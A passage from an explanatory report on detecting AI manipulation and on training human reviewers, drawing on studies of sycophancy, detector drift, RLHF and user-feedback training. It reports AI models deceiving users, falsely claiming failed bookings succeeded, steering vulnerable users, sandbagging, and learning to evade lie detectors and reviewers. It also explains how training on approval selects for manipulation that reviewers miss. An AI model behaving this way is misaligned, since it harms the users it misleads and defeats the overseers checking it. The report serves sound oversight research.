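People can also resist manipulation without reporting it. Participants in the *AI Watchdog* experiment could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the ten replies. Alerts that people could dismiss made them much less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations, but hardly changed how often they flagged its manipulative replies (4.3%, compared with 3.7% for people without help). Perhaps they saw no point in flagging a reply that an alert had already warned them about. Judging the alerts only by the number of flags would have missed their effect on whether people followed the recommendations.

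The reverse happened in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books, and put a "Sponsored" label next to those books. People's average score for identifying the promoted books roughly doubled, from 18% to 35%. Yet 56% of them still chose a promoted book, compared with 61% of those who had no warning, a difference that could be chance. (The comparison is not a strict one, because the researchers tested the two groups a few weeks apart.)

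A shopper can see the label and still like the book, so choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake. But the label may also have drawn attention to the praise for the sponsored book, when the model's success was most closely associated with how it described the other books. It added caveats to those descriptions or wrote them without enthusiasm, so a shopper who discounted the praise would still have had a poor impression of the alternatives.

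Learning about the experiment afterwards changed few decisions. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. After the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade.

### Approval and regret

People's opinion of an assistant can also be a poor guide to how much it has influenced them. In one experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate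 version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked with. The instructions changed the accurate version's tone and its disagreement at the same time, so participants may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement. Either way, a reviewer who judged the versions by how they made her feel would have seen large differences between them, even though they changed people's minds about equally often.

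Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to examine 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from a week in December 2025, for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more approval than average.

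Most of this would not count as manipulation in service of a hidden goal, because the assistant usually confirmed what people already believed, often at their request. But the conversations show what people noticed. In a few cases, users had evidently adopted a false belief that the assistant had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Most of them still held the belief. Users who had sent someone a message written by the assistant were more likely to express regret, often because the message had not sounded like them.

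The people with regrets noticed that something was wrong only after they had acted. There may be many more like them, because the researchers could see regret only if the person came back to the same conversation and expressed it.

### Testing reviewers for both

An organisation that wants reviewers both to notice manipulation and to resist it has to test each ability separately. Suppose 100 reviewers read an AI answer that secretly promotes one supplier, and 80 of them flag it. When all 100 are then asked to choose a supplier, 55 pick the promoted one. Of another 100 reviewers who read an honest answer to the same question, only 40 pick that supplier. Although 80% of the first group flagged the manipulative answer, it still raised support for the supplier by 15 percentage points. The comparison has to include everyone in the first group, because the 80 who flagged the answer may have been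 less keen on the supplier to begin with.

Resisting manipulation can matter even when a reviewer's only job is to flag it. She might correctly report an answer as manipulative but still repeat one of its misleading claims in her report, or rely on that claim when she judges the next answer.

Reading transcripts may offer some protection, particularly against flattery. If an AI tells a man he was right to shout at his sister, a stranger reading the conversation has no pride at stake and may find it easier to disagree. She has less of an advantage when the AI misleads people by leaving out facts, since she can't see those facts either.

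*AI Watchdog* offers weak evidence that people reading a chatbot's replies can spot manipulation much better than people talking to it. Two of the researchers independently read 150 replies, each shown with only the user's previous message, without knowing which were meant to be manipulative. Each researcher identified 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and wrongly flagged only two of the other 99, which gives a d' above 3. Participants in every group flagged, on average, fewer than 11% of the manipulative replies. But the two researchers had helped design the study, knew which five patterns to look for, and had no other task, while the participants were also planning a trip. Reading instead of taking part may therefore explain little of the gap.

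None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to talk with an AI system and others to read the same conversations. Jones and colleagues compared students who talked with an assistant to students who saw only a one-line message giving its answer, but that message contained none of the arguments a transcript would. In Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection, people who talked with the speaker were more trusting than onlookers but about as accurate. Researchers could test whether the same is true of AI by having a second person read each conversation from an experiment like DISARM, then measuring whether that person flags it and how much their belief changes.

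## Do the signs last when models change or are trained on human approval?

Reviewers learn to spot manipulation from the models available during their training. Companies then replace those models, often within months, and train the new ones partly on human approval. The signs reviewers learned can stop working because of drift, when a new model has different habits for reasons unrelated to what reviewers notice. They can also stop working because of selection, when training rewards outputs people approve of and so makes the signs people notice rarer. Drift can make manipulation easier or harder to see, but selection mostly makes it harder.

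### When a new model has different habits

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who can spot one model's manipulation can still spot its successor's. The closest evidence is about programs that detect AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT existed. The researchers had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite each abstract. They trained detectors on some models' rewrites and tested them on other models' rewrites, setting each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

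Detectors trained on the model they were judging caught nearly all of its rewrites. Those trained only on the same company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 new models, but missed most of those from the other two, GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Share of AI rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's earlier models | Llama 4 | 99.2% |
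| Meta's earlier models | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's earlier models | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Any one of the three GPT-5.6 models | GPT-4 | 0.2% or less |
| GPT-4o only | Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 only (Alibaba) | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 86% |

The detectors failed suddenly, at the two releases where the vocabulary had changed most, rather than getting steadily worse with age. Between Llama 4 and Muse-Glimmer, the sensitivity (d') of detectors trained on Meta's earlier models fell from about 4.7 to 0.55. But a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97% of that model's rewrites, so the text still contained plenty of signs, though different ones from before.

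Running all 23 detectors side by side to cover every model caught almost all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models' rewrites wrongly flagged only about 1%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Journals face this trade-off because they don't know which model an author used, but a bank that reviews its own AI assistant can prepare its reviewers for that one model.

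In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested how much a few examples from new models help a detector recognize their writing. The detector, also called SnapJudge, uses an image of a passage from a scientific paper to classify whether an AI wrote it. They had trained it on passages from 15 models before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They tested it on 100 mathematical proofs and 100 prose passages from each new model, then retrained it with 269 passages from GPT-6 Astra and 881 from Opus 5.5, which together made up only about 1.5% of its training data.

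| Share of AI passages caught | Proofs | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier leading models | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before retraining | 20% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after retraining | 75% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, before retraining | 43% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after retraining | 59% | 60% |

The recovery was large but incomplete and uneven. A version of the detector that read the papers' LaTeX source code rose only from 41.5% to 42% on Opus 5.5's prose.

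The initial drop also looks worse than it was, because the detector's threshold let it flag only one human passage in 20,000. At a threshold that strict, a moderate loss of sensitivity removes most of the detections. If the detector's scores are normally distributed even that far into the tails, catching 20% of the proofs means a d' of about 3. Under the same assumption, with a more ordinary false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would have caught about 92% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs before any retraining.

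### What this suggests about people

If people are like these detectors, reviewers who do excellently on one model could do poorly on the next, and the time since their training would not reliably predict when that happens. A modest number of labelled examples from the new model might then restore much of their skill. The Czech readers of AI text improved within 17 corrected pairs, which is some evidence that people can adjust quickly.

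None of this shows that a short refresher course would work for people. SnapJudge had already been trained on tens of thousands of passages, and retraining a program involves going through all the old examples as well as the new ones. People may rely on a wider range of cues, which would protect them, or they may keep using cues that have stopped working. Annotator 3, whose accuracy fell sharply on o1-pro's articles, never got any corrections, so we don't know whether a few would have helped.

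Detecting authorship also depends on habits of style, which a company can change without meaning to. Some signs of manipulation should be more stable. An exaggerated danger is still exaggerated when a new model describes it in different words. But a new model might manipulate people in different situations. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the ranking of models by how much they manipulated did not carry over from one task to another. Reviewers who know that a model doesn't manipulate people about products therefore can't assume the same about medical decisions.

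### When training rewards whatever gets through

Selection is a more serious problem because it can cause reviewers to miss more manipulation even when their skill is unchanged. Suppose half of a model's manipulative outputs are crude and half are subtle. Reviewers catch 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 45% overall. The company then trains the model on the outputs that reviewers let through, and each kind's share of the model's new manipulative outputs matches its share of those that got through.

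Of every 100 manipulative outputs, 10 crude ones and 45 subtle ones get through. Subtle outputs make up 82% (45 of 55) of the manipulation in the next round. Each round multiplies the ratio of subtle to crude outputs by 4.5 (0.9/0.2).

| | Crude share | Subtle share | Share of all manipulation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| After one round | 18% | 82% | 23% |
| After two rounds | 5% | 95% | 13% |

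The reviewers are as skilled as before and would still catch 45% of the manipulation in a test made from the original examples. But they catch 13% in the current model's outputs, and further rounds would bring that close to 10%.

The example assumes that the model produces only two kinds of manipulation, that reviewers never improve, and that only their verdicts affect the mix. In real training, the mix could change more slowly, because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. It could also change faster, because a model can discover kinds of manipulation that were not in the original mix.

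The example also leaves out honest outputs, so it shows which kind of manipulation survives but not how much manipulation there is. Training on approved outputs could reduce the total, since it removes most of the crude kind. Whether the subtle kind spreads depends on how often reviewers wrongly flag honest outputs. If they flag 5% of them, they approve honest outputs more often than subtly manipulative ones (95% against 90%), and subtle manipulation slowly becomes rarer. If they flag 20%, it slowly spreads. Marta, the imaginary reviewer, flagged 52% of innocent outputs after her course. If she caught only 10% of subtle manipulation, each round of training on her approvals would nearly double its ratio to honest outputs.

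### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of training. The experiment used small models that are now obsolete, and it studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models on approval. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one rates highly.

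In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

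| Task and source of the training reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

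The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

After training, some of the signs people had relied on were gone. For example, the model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Its arguments for wrong answers were now more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when they failed more of the full test set than its earlier programs had.

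However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The model that supplied the rewards did not see the story. Training could therefore still teach the model being trained to sound right, but not to answer correctly.

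Chandna and colleagues reran one of the question-answering setups with the full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and there was no longer any sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. The original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

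The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, because a competent company would let its model read the story. It is better evidence of what happens when a model is rewarded for arguments that nobody can check. Reviewers with too little time or knowledge may well reward such arguments. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already caused this in deployed products.

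### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on approval produced manipulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that initially behaved well in most of their tests, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other AI models playing the users.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use, leave out the dangers of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views, because the simulated users rewarded these responses. In one task, it had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and the users could not see the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

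In the therapy conversations, the model also learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who rewarded it, even when they were only 2% of users, and appropriate advice to the rest. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. Reading mostly good advice could also make her more confident in the model. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect any change in this model either.

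Williams and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the filter removed a crude kind of manipulation and a subtler kind replaced it, as in the arithmetic above. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

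No real users took part, and the researchers had designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people give them. The sycophancy experiments found that real people do sometimes prefer flattery. Paid reviewers should be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. But it can still learn what works on reviewers in general, and reviewers who talk with it reveal something about themselves.

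Later experiments have produced similar results in other simulated settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful.

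### Keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training

One way to keep the signs that reviewers know useful is never to use the reviewers' verdicts as a training reward. Training then doesn't favor manipulation that they miss over manipulation that they catch, and the mix in the arithmetic above stays at 50:50.

A company that finds manipulation in its model will want to remove it, most obviously by training against it, but this can favor manipulation that reviewers miss. The same thing happens without direct training if the company tries several versions of a model and releases the one reviewers flag least. Training on users' ratings can also have this effect, because users and reviewers probably notice many of the same things.

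Training against a detector doesn't always backfire, however. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Their lie detector looked at a model's internal activity. In their scheme, a lie that the detector missed earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a lie that it caught lost 1. If the detector catches a share h of lies, a model that can't tell which ones it will catch can expect this reward for lying:

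2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. But a model that tries many different answers may find a kind of lie that the detector usually misses, and that kind of lie would earn more than honesty whatever the detector's overall hit rate.

The results fit this reasoning. Some models that tried out their own answers during training learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. Others became honest, either because the detector's hit rate was high enough or because a strong penalty kept them close to an honest starting model. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates. A company could therefore have some success training on accurate verdicts, but people who catch 47% of lies, like the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review,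 are a poor substitute for an accurate detector.

Companies can also have people rate an assistant after seeing how its advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on the ratings of simulated customers. When customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose but their purchases suited them less and less. One assistant claimed that two products had a feature the customer needed, when neither did. When customers saw a simulation of how their purchase had turned out before rating, the assistant learned to admit that none of the products had the feature. Training on these later ratings weakens the incentive to manipulate and doesn't depend on anyone noticing manipulation.

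### Signs that are costly to remove

Reviewers can also rely on signs of manipulation that a model can't drop unless it stops manipulating. A model loses little by dropping appeals to fear, since Akbulut and colleagues found that using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make a model more successful. It may lose more by dropping flattery, which seems to help persuasion, but a model can often persuade people without flattery.

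The booking assistant left a sign that was much harder to remove, because the user ended up without a ticket whether the assistant lied about the booking or talked them out of travelling. A reviewer who knew only what the lies sounded like would have missed the change of tactic, but comparing what users had asked for with what they got would have exposed both tactics. Similarly, a wrong program can pass the few tests that a reviewer thinks of, but it can't pass a complete set.

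The same applies to Ines, whose bank's assistant didn't tell her she could save £1,200 a year by clearing her card debt. The assistant can change its tone, its vocabulary and the facts it mentions. But if it tells her clearly about the £1,200, she may well pay off the debt, and the bank would lose the interest. The omission is therefore a lasting sign, though it doesn't show in the wording. Training on approval can make a reviewer's first impression of the wording useless more easily than any other part of her skill.

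### Why poker players keep improving

Poker is an encouraging comparison because players get better even though their opponents adapt to them. A manipulative model's wording is like a nervous habit that gives away a bluff, because an opponent who learns about the habit can suppress it. Betting is harder to disguise. An opponent who bets £100 as a bluff to win a £100 pot loses money over time unless the player folds at least half the time, assuming the bluff always loses when called. Opponents can vary how often they bluff, but they still lose money when a bluff fails.

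The rules and the deck also stay the same, so what a player learns about the odds this year will still be true next year. Players get reliable feedback whenever they call a bet, because they see the other hand and win or lose money. They learn less when they fold, since the winner doesn't have to show any cards.

A reviewer who approves a manipulative output may never learn that it was manipulative, just as a poker player who folds to a bluff never sees the cards. The AI system may also have been trained on the verdicts of thousands of reviewers, while she has only her own experience to learn from. Poker players' intuition can still be useful against opponents who adapt, but they can pay to see the cards, and reviewers often have no way to check whether an output was manipulative.

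## What training and feedback would have to look like

Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, so a training programme has to tell them. If one output in 1,000 is manipulative and a reviewer reads 200 a day, she would need 500 working days, or about two years, to see 100 manipulative outputs. Even then, she would learn little from most of them, because nobody would tell her which outputs were manipulative.

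An organisation could speed up a reviewer's training by mixing outputs with known answers into her queue. If she reads 200 outputs a day and 5% are planted, she sees ten planted cases a day and reaches 100 in ten working days. The right answer can appear on her screen as soon as she gives her verdict.

A trainee needs more cases when the signs of manipulation are weaker. By the rough formula given earlier, she needs at least 180 labelled cases to learn a sign as strong as the better cues to lying, and at least 1,600 to learn one as weak as the typical cue. At ten cases a day, that takes 18 working days for the stronger sign and 160 for the weaker one. The formula assumes that half the cases are honest, so the planted cases have to include honest outputs too.

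Some reviewers read too few transcripts to get enough practice from planted cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week, out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. If 5% of the transcripts they read were planted, the whole team would need 40 weeks to see 100 planted cases, so its members would have to practise in separate sessions.

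Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want companies to test their reviewers with planted cases. Testers would hide flaws in the work of AI agents, such as a back door in a code change, and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the people. Similarly, American clinical laboratories must already process test samples, whose correct results they aren't told, alongside those of real patients. Researchers have tested automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

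### Where the known answers can come from

The easiest way to get labelled cases is to instruct a model to steer people, as in the physicians' trial. A developer can also train a hidden behaviour into a model, which leaves no instruction to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours and four training methods. Several of the behaviours are close to manipulation, such as flattering everybody, steering conversations so that users become attached to the model, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

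Researchers have tested human teams on models like these in "auditing games", where a team has limited time to find what someone has planted in the model, with mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a tool for such investigations that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may reveal things in that message that it has learned to hide in its replies.

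*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a much less successful team. Three or four investigators had 160 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

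They had misjudged the innocent models partly because the opposing team had given those models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Sandbagging isn't manipulation, and one team with five models is a tiny sample. But reviewers could easily make the same mistake if their training contained only manipulative and ordinary outputs, since anything strange would then look like manipulation.

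A planted label can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. A trainer who relied on the other six would sometimes tell reviewers they had missed something that wasn't there.

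Debriefed conversations are a third source. A volunteer talks with a model that has a hidden goal and makes a decision, then learns what the goal was and says what they think influenced the decision. The bookshop experiment ended with a debriefing, though its purpose was not to train anyone. Reviewers would learn from these conversations which steering had worked on a real person. The label should still come from the model's instructions, because the volunteer may not know what influenced them.

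Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) have already used labelled transcripts to test untrained people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, members of the public answered multiple-choice questions about three sets of material on deception, and got 78% right on one set, 73% on another and 44% on the third. In the first set, people were good at catching social engineering (tricking someone into giving up information or access), while the AI model GPT-5-mini was better at catching technical threats. If a course tested its graduates on only one of these sets, their measured skill could depend heavily on which set it used.

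### Whether planted manipulation resembles the natural kind

If 5% of the outputs a reviewer sees are planted examples of manipulation, about 98% of the manipulative outputs she sees will be planted. If she learns to recognise manipulation at all, she will learn to recognise the planted kind. Whether she also recognises manipulation that nobody planted depends on how similar the two kinds are, and there is little evidence on that.

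AuditBench gives some reason to worry. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator try to identify planted behaviours in models, and its success depended heavily on how the models had acquired them. It succeeded in 51% of attempts on average when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22% when models had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had received the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours in general may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training, because the narrow retraining used to plant them changes only a small part of the model.

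The difference could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about how to hide something might reveal it in that reasoning, whereas one that has learned to hide it without such reasoning would not. Since nobody knows which kind of planted model is most realistic, it is safest to use several kinds and keep some back for testing.

An organisation can also slowly collect natural cases. If one output in 1,000 were manipulative, fifty reviewers who each read 200 outputs a day would see about ten manipulative ones daily. Most would go unnoticed, but comparing many conversations or following up what happened to users would confirm a few. After a year there might be enough for a small test. If reviewers who had taken the course caught 80% of the planted cases but only 40% of the natural ones, the course would need different examples. Even 40% would overstate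 their performance, because the test could include only natural cases that somebody had managed to confirm.

### Why rare things get missed

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a simulated baggage search run by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

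Much of the effect is a change in response bias. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people report fewer of them, so hits and false alarms both fall, and they decide more quickly that nothing is there. If rarity led Ruth, the hypothetical reviewer, to raise her threshold by half a standard deviation, she would flag 40% of manipulative outputs instead of 60%, and 9% of innocent ones instead of 20%. Her sensitivity would be the same, but she would miss most of the manipulative outputs.

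Airports give screeners feedback through threat image projection, in which software adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats hardly ever occur. Airports also use the results to assess individual screeners, and in the United States those who fall below a monthly standard have to retrain.

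*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, and screeners found the work more engaging. American performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works in the United States. Becker and colleagues also tested the principle themselves by having students search for a letter T or O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In some blocks the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target, and usually showed the students afterwards where it had been.

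| Target in the final experiment | Found without planted displays | Found with planted displays |
|---|---|---|
| The letter in 80% of the planted displays | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter in 20% of the planted displays | 66.9% | 69.9% |

(The second difference could be chance.)

In an earlier experiment, all the planted displays contained the same letter, and detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted Ts drew people's eyes towards T-like shapes, which doesn't help them find an O.

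If reading works the same way, reviewers who see a lot of planted flattery will look for flattery and get no better at noticing missing facts. This is an inference from experiments with letters on a screen, and practice may carry over within some wider categories. In Wolfe's original version, which used knives and guns, the planted weapons were not the same ones that people later had to find. An organisation should still plant every kind of manipulation it cares about, because it can't assume that practice on one will help with another.

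In the final experiment, planted displays helped even when nobody told the students the answers, apparently because targets seemed more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since someone who misses a planted target and never hears about it has no reason to think that targets are common.

Planting cases may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. False alarms stayed below about 2% in the letter experiments, but people rarely mistake an L for a T, and manipulation is much easier to confuse with honest advice. Planting cases may not be the best use of people's time either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases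 did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Tired reviewers and trusted machines

Reviewers tire over long queues. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, accuracy fell after about 30 items. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval can make review reflexive, until people disengage and eventually lose the knowledge they need to review properly. A reviewer's score from half an hour in the morning, when she is fresh, is a poor guide to her performance late in the afternoon, so planted cases should appear throughout the day.

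Working with an automated assistant adds two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss what the assistant didn't flag. Earlier reviews of automation bias, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people worked on labels suggested by an AI system, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

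Xu and colleagues saw a related problem when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to hard questions, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model itself had answered correctly. On questions it had answered wrongly, where people needed to overrule it, accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could have been chance.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports having reviewers record their own rating before they see the assistant's verdict, since committing first reduces over-reliance. This also gives the organisation a record of what each reviewer thought on her own.

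### What a flag is worth

If manipulation is rare, most of even an excellent reviewer's flags will be false alarms. A reviewer who flags 90% of manipulative outputs and 5% of innocent ones has a d' of about 2.9, close to that of the experts who could recognise AI-written articles.

| Manipulative outputs per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
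| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

When one output in 1,000 is manipulative, as in the bottom row, more than 98% of her flags are wrong. For half of them to be right at the same hit rate, she would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 non-manipulative outputs. That requires a d' of about 4.4, which probably no one can achieve.

Planted cases can make a reviewer's flags seem more reliable to her than they are. Suppose that on a day with ten planted manipulative outputs, she correctly flags nine of them and wrongly flags nine or ten innocent outputs. About half her flags will seem right to her, but among the outputs that nobody planted, fewer than one flag in 50 is right. Managers should therefore exclude the planted cases when they estimate how much to trust a flag.

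A flag can still be a good reason to look further. Suppose an automated monitor first screens all 100,000 outputs, catching 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It sends the same reviewer 1,079 outputs, of which 7% are manipulative. She now raises 72 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so most of her flags are right. This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The other 20 manipulative outputs never reach her, so someone still needs to review a random sample of the outputs the monitor didn't flag.

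### A training regime

Nobody has tried a complete programme for teaching reviewers to recognise AI manipulation. The one below combines methods tested on other judgements about AI outputs, methods borrowed from other fields, and some that are only proposals.

| Step | Status | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect varied cases with innocent look-alikes | Borrowed | Auditing games |
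| 2. Interview the best reviewers about their cues | Borrowed | Neonatal nursing |
| 3. Practise with immediate feedback | Tested, on AI-written text | Czech readers |
| 4. Score confidence as well as verdicts | Partly tested, on AI-written text | Czech readers; the scoring rule is a proposal |
| 5. Examine reviewers on unseen models and goals | Borrowed | Tests of software detectors |
| 6. Plant cases in daily work | Borrowed | Airport screening |
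| 7. Retrain at each model release | Borrowed | Airport screening and software detectors |
| 8. Stop relying on hunches where tests show no skill | Proposed | None directly |

The first step is to build a collection of example outputs. Each manipulative output should be paired with an honest answer from the same model to the same person's question. The collection also needs cases that look manipulative but aren't, such as a frightening warning that is true, a real deadline, or a careless omission by an assistant with no hidden goal. Reviewers should see whatever they would see at work, including the user's situation and, if possible, the operator's instructions. Before using a case, somebody has to check that the model actually behaved as labeled.

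Next, the organisation tests its reviewers to find the best ones and interviews them about particular cases, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses. It should then check every cue from the interviews against the labelled collection. If a cue is as common in honest outputs as in manipulative ones, the course should leave it out, however much the experts believe in it.

Trainees then practise in sessions of about 30 cases, half of them honest. For each case, a trainee gives a verdict and points to whatever influenced her. She immediately sees the right answer, the hidden goal if there was one, and the honest partner. Showing the partner is a proposed addition to the Czech experiment's method. It should help trainees notice omissions, since a missing fact is much easier to see beside an answer that includes it.

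She also states how likely she thinks it is that the output is manipulative, and gets a score for that estimate. Without scoring, it might mean little. In a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied a lot. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly:

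penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the output was manipulative and 0 if it wasn't. Someone who says 90% about an honest output gets a penalty of 0.81, while someone who says 60% gets 0.36. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

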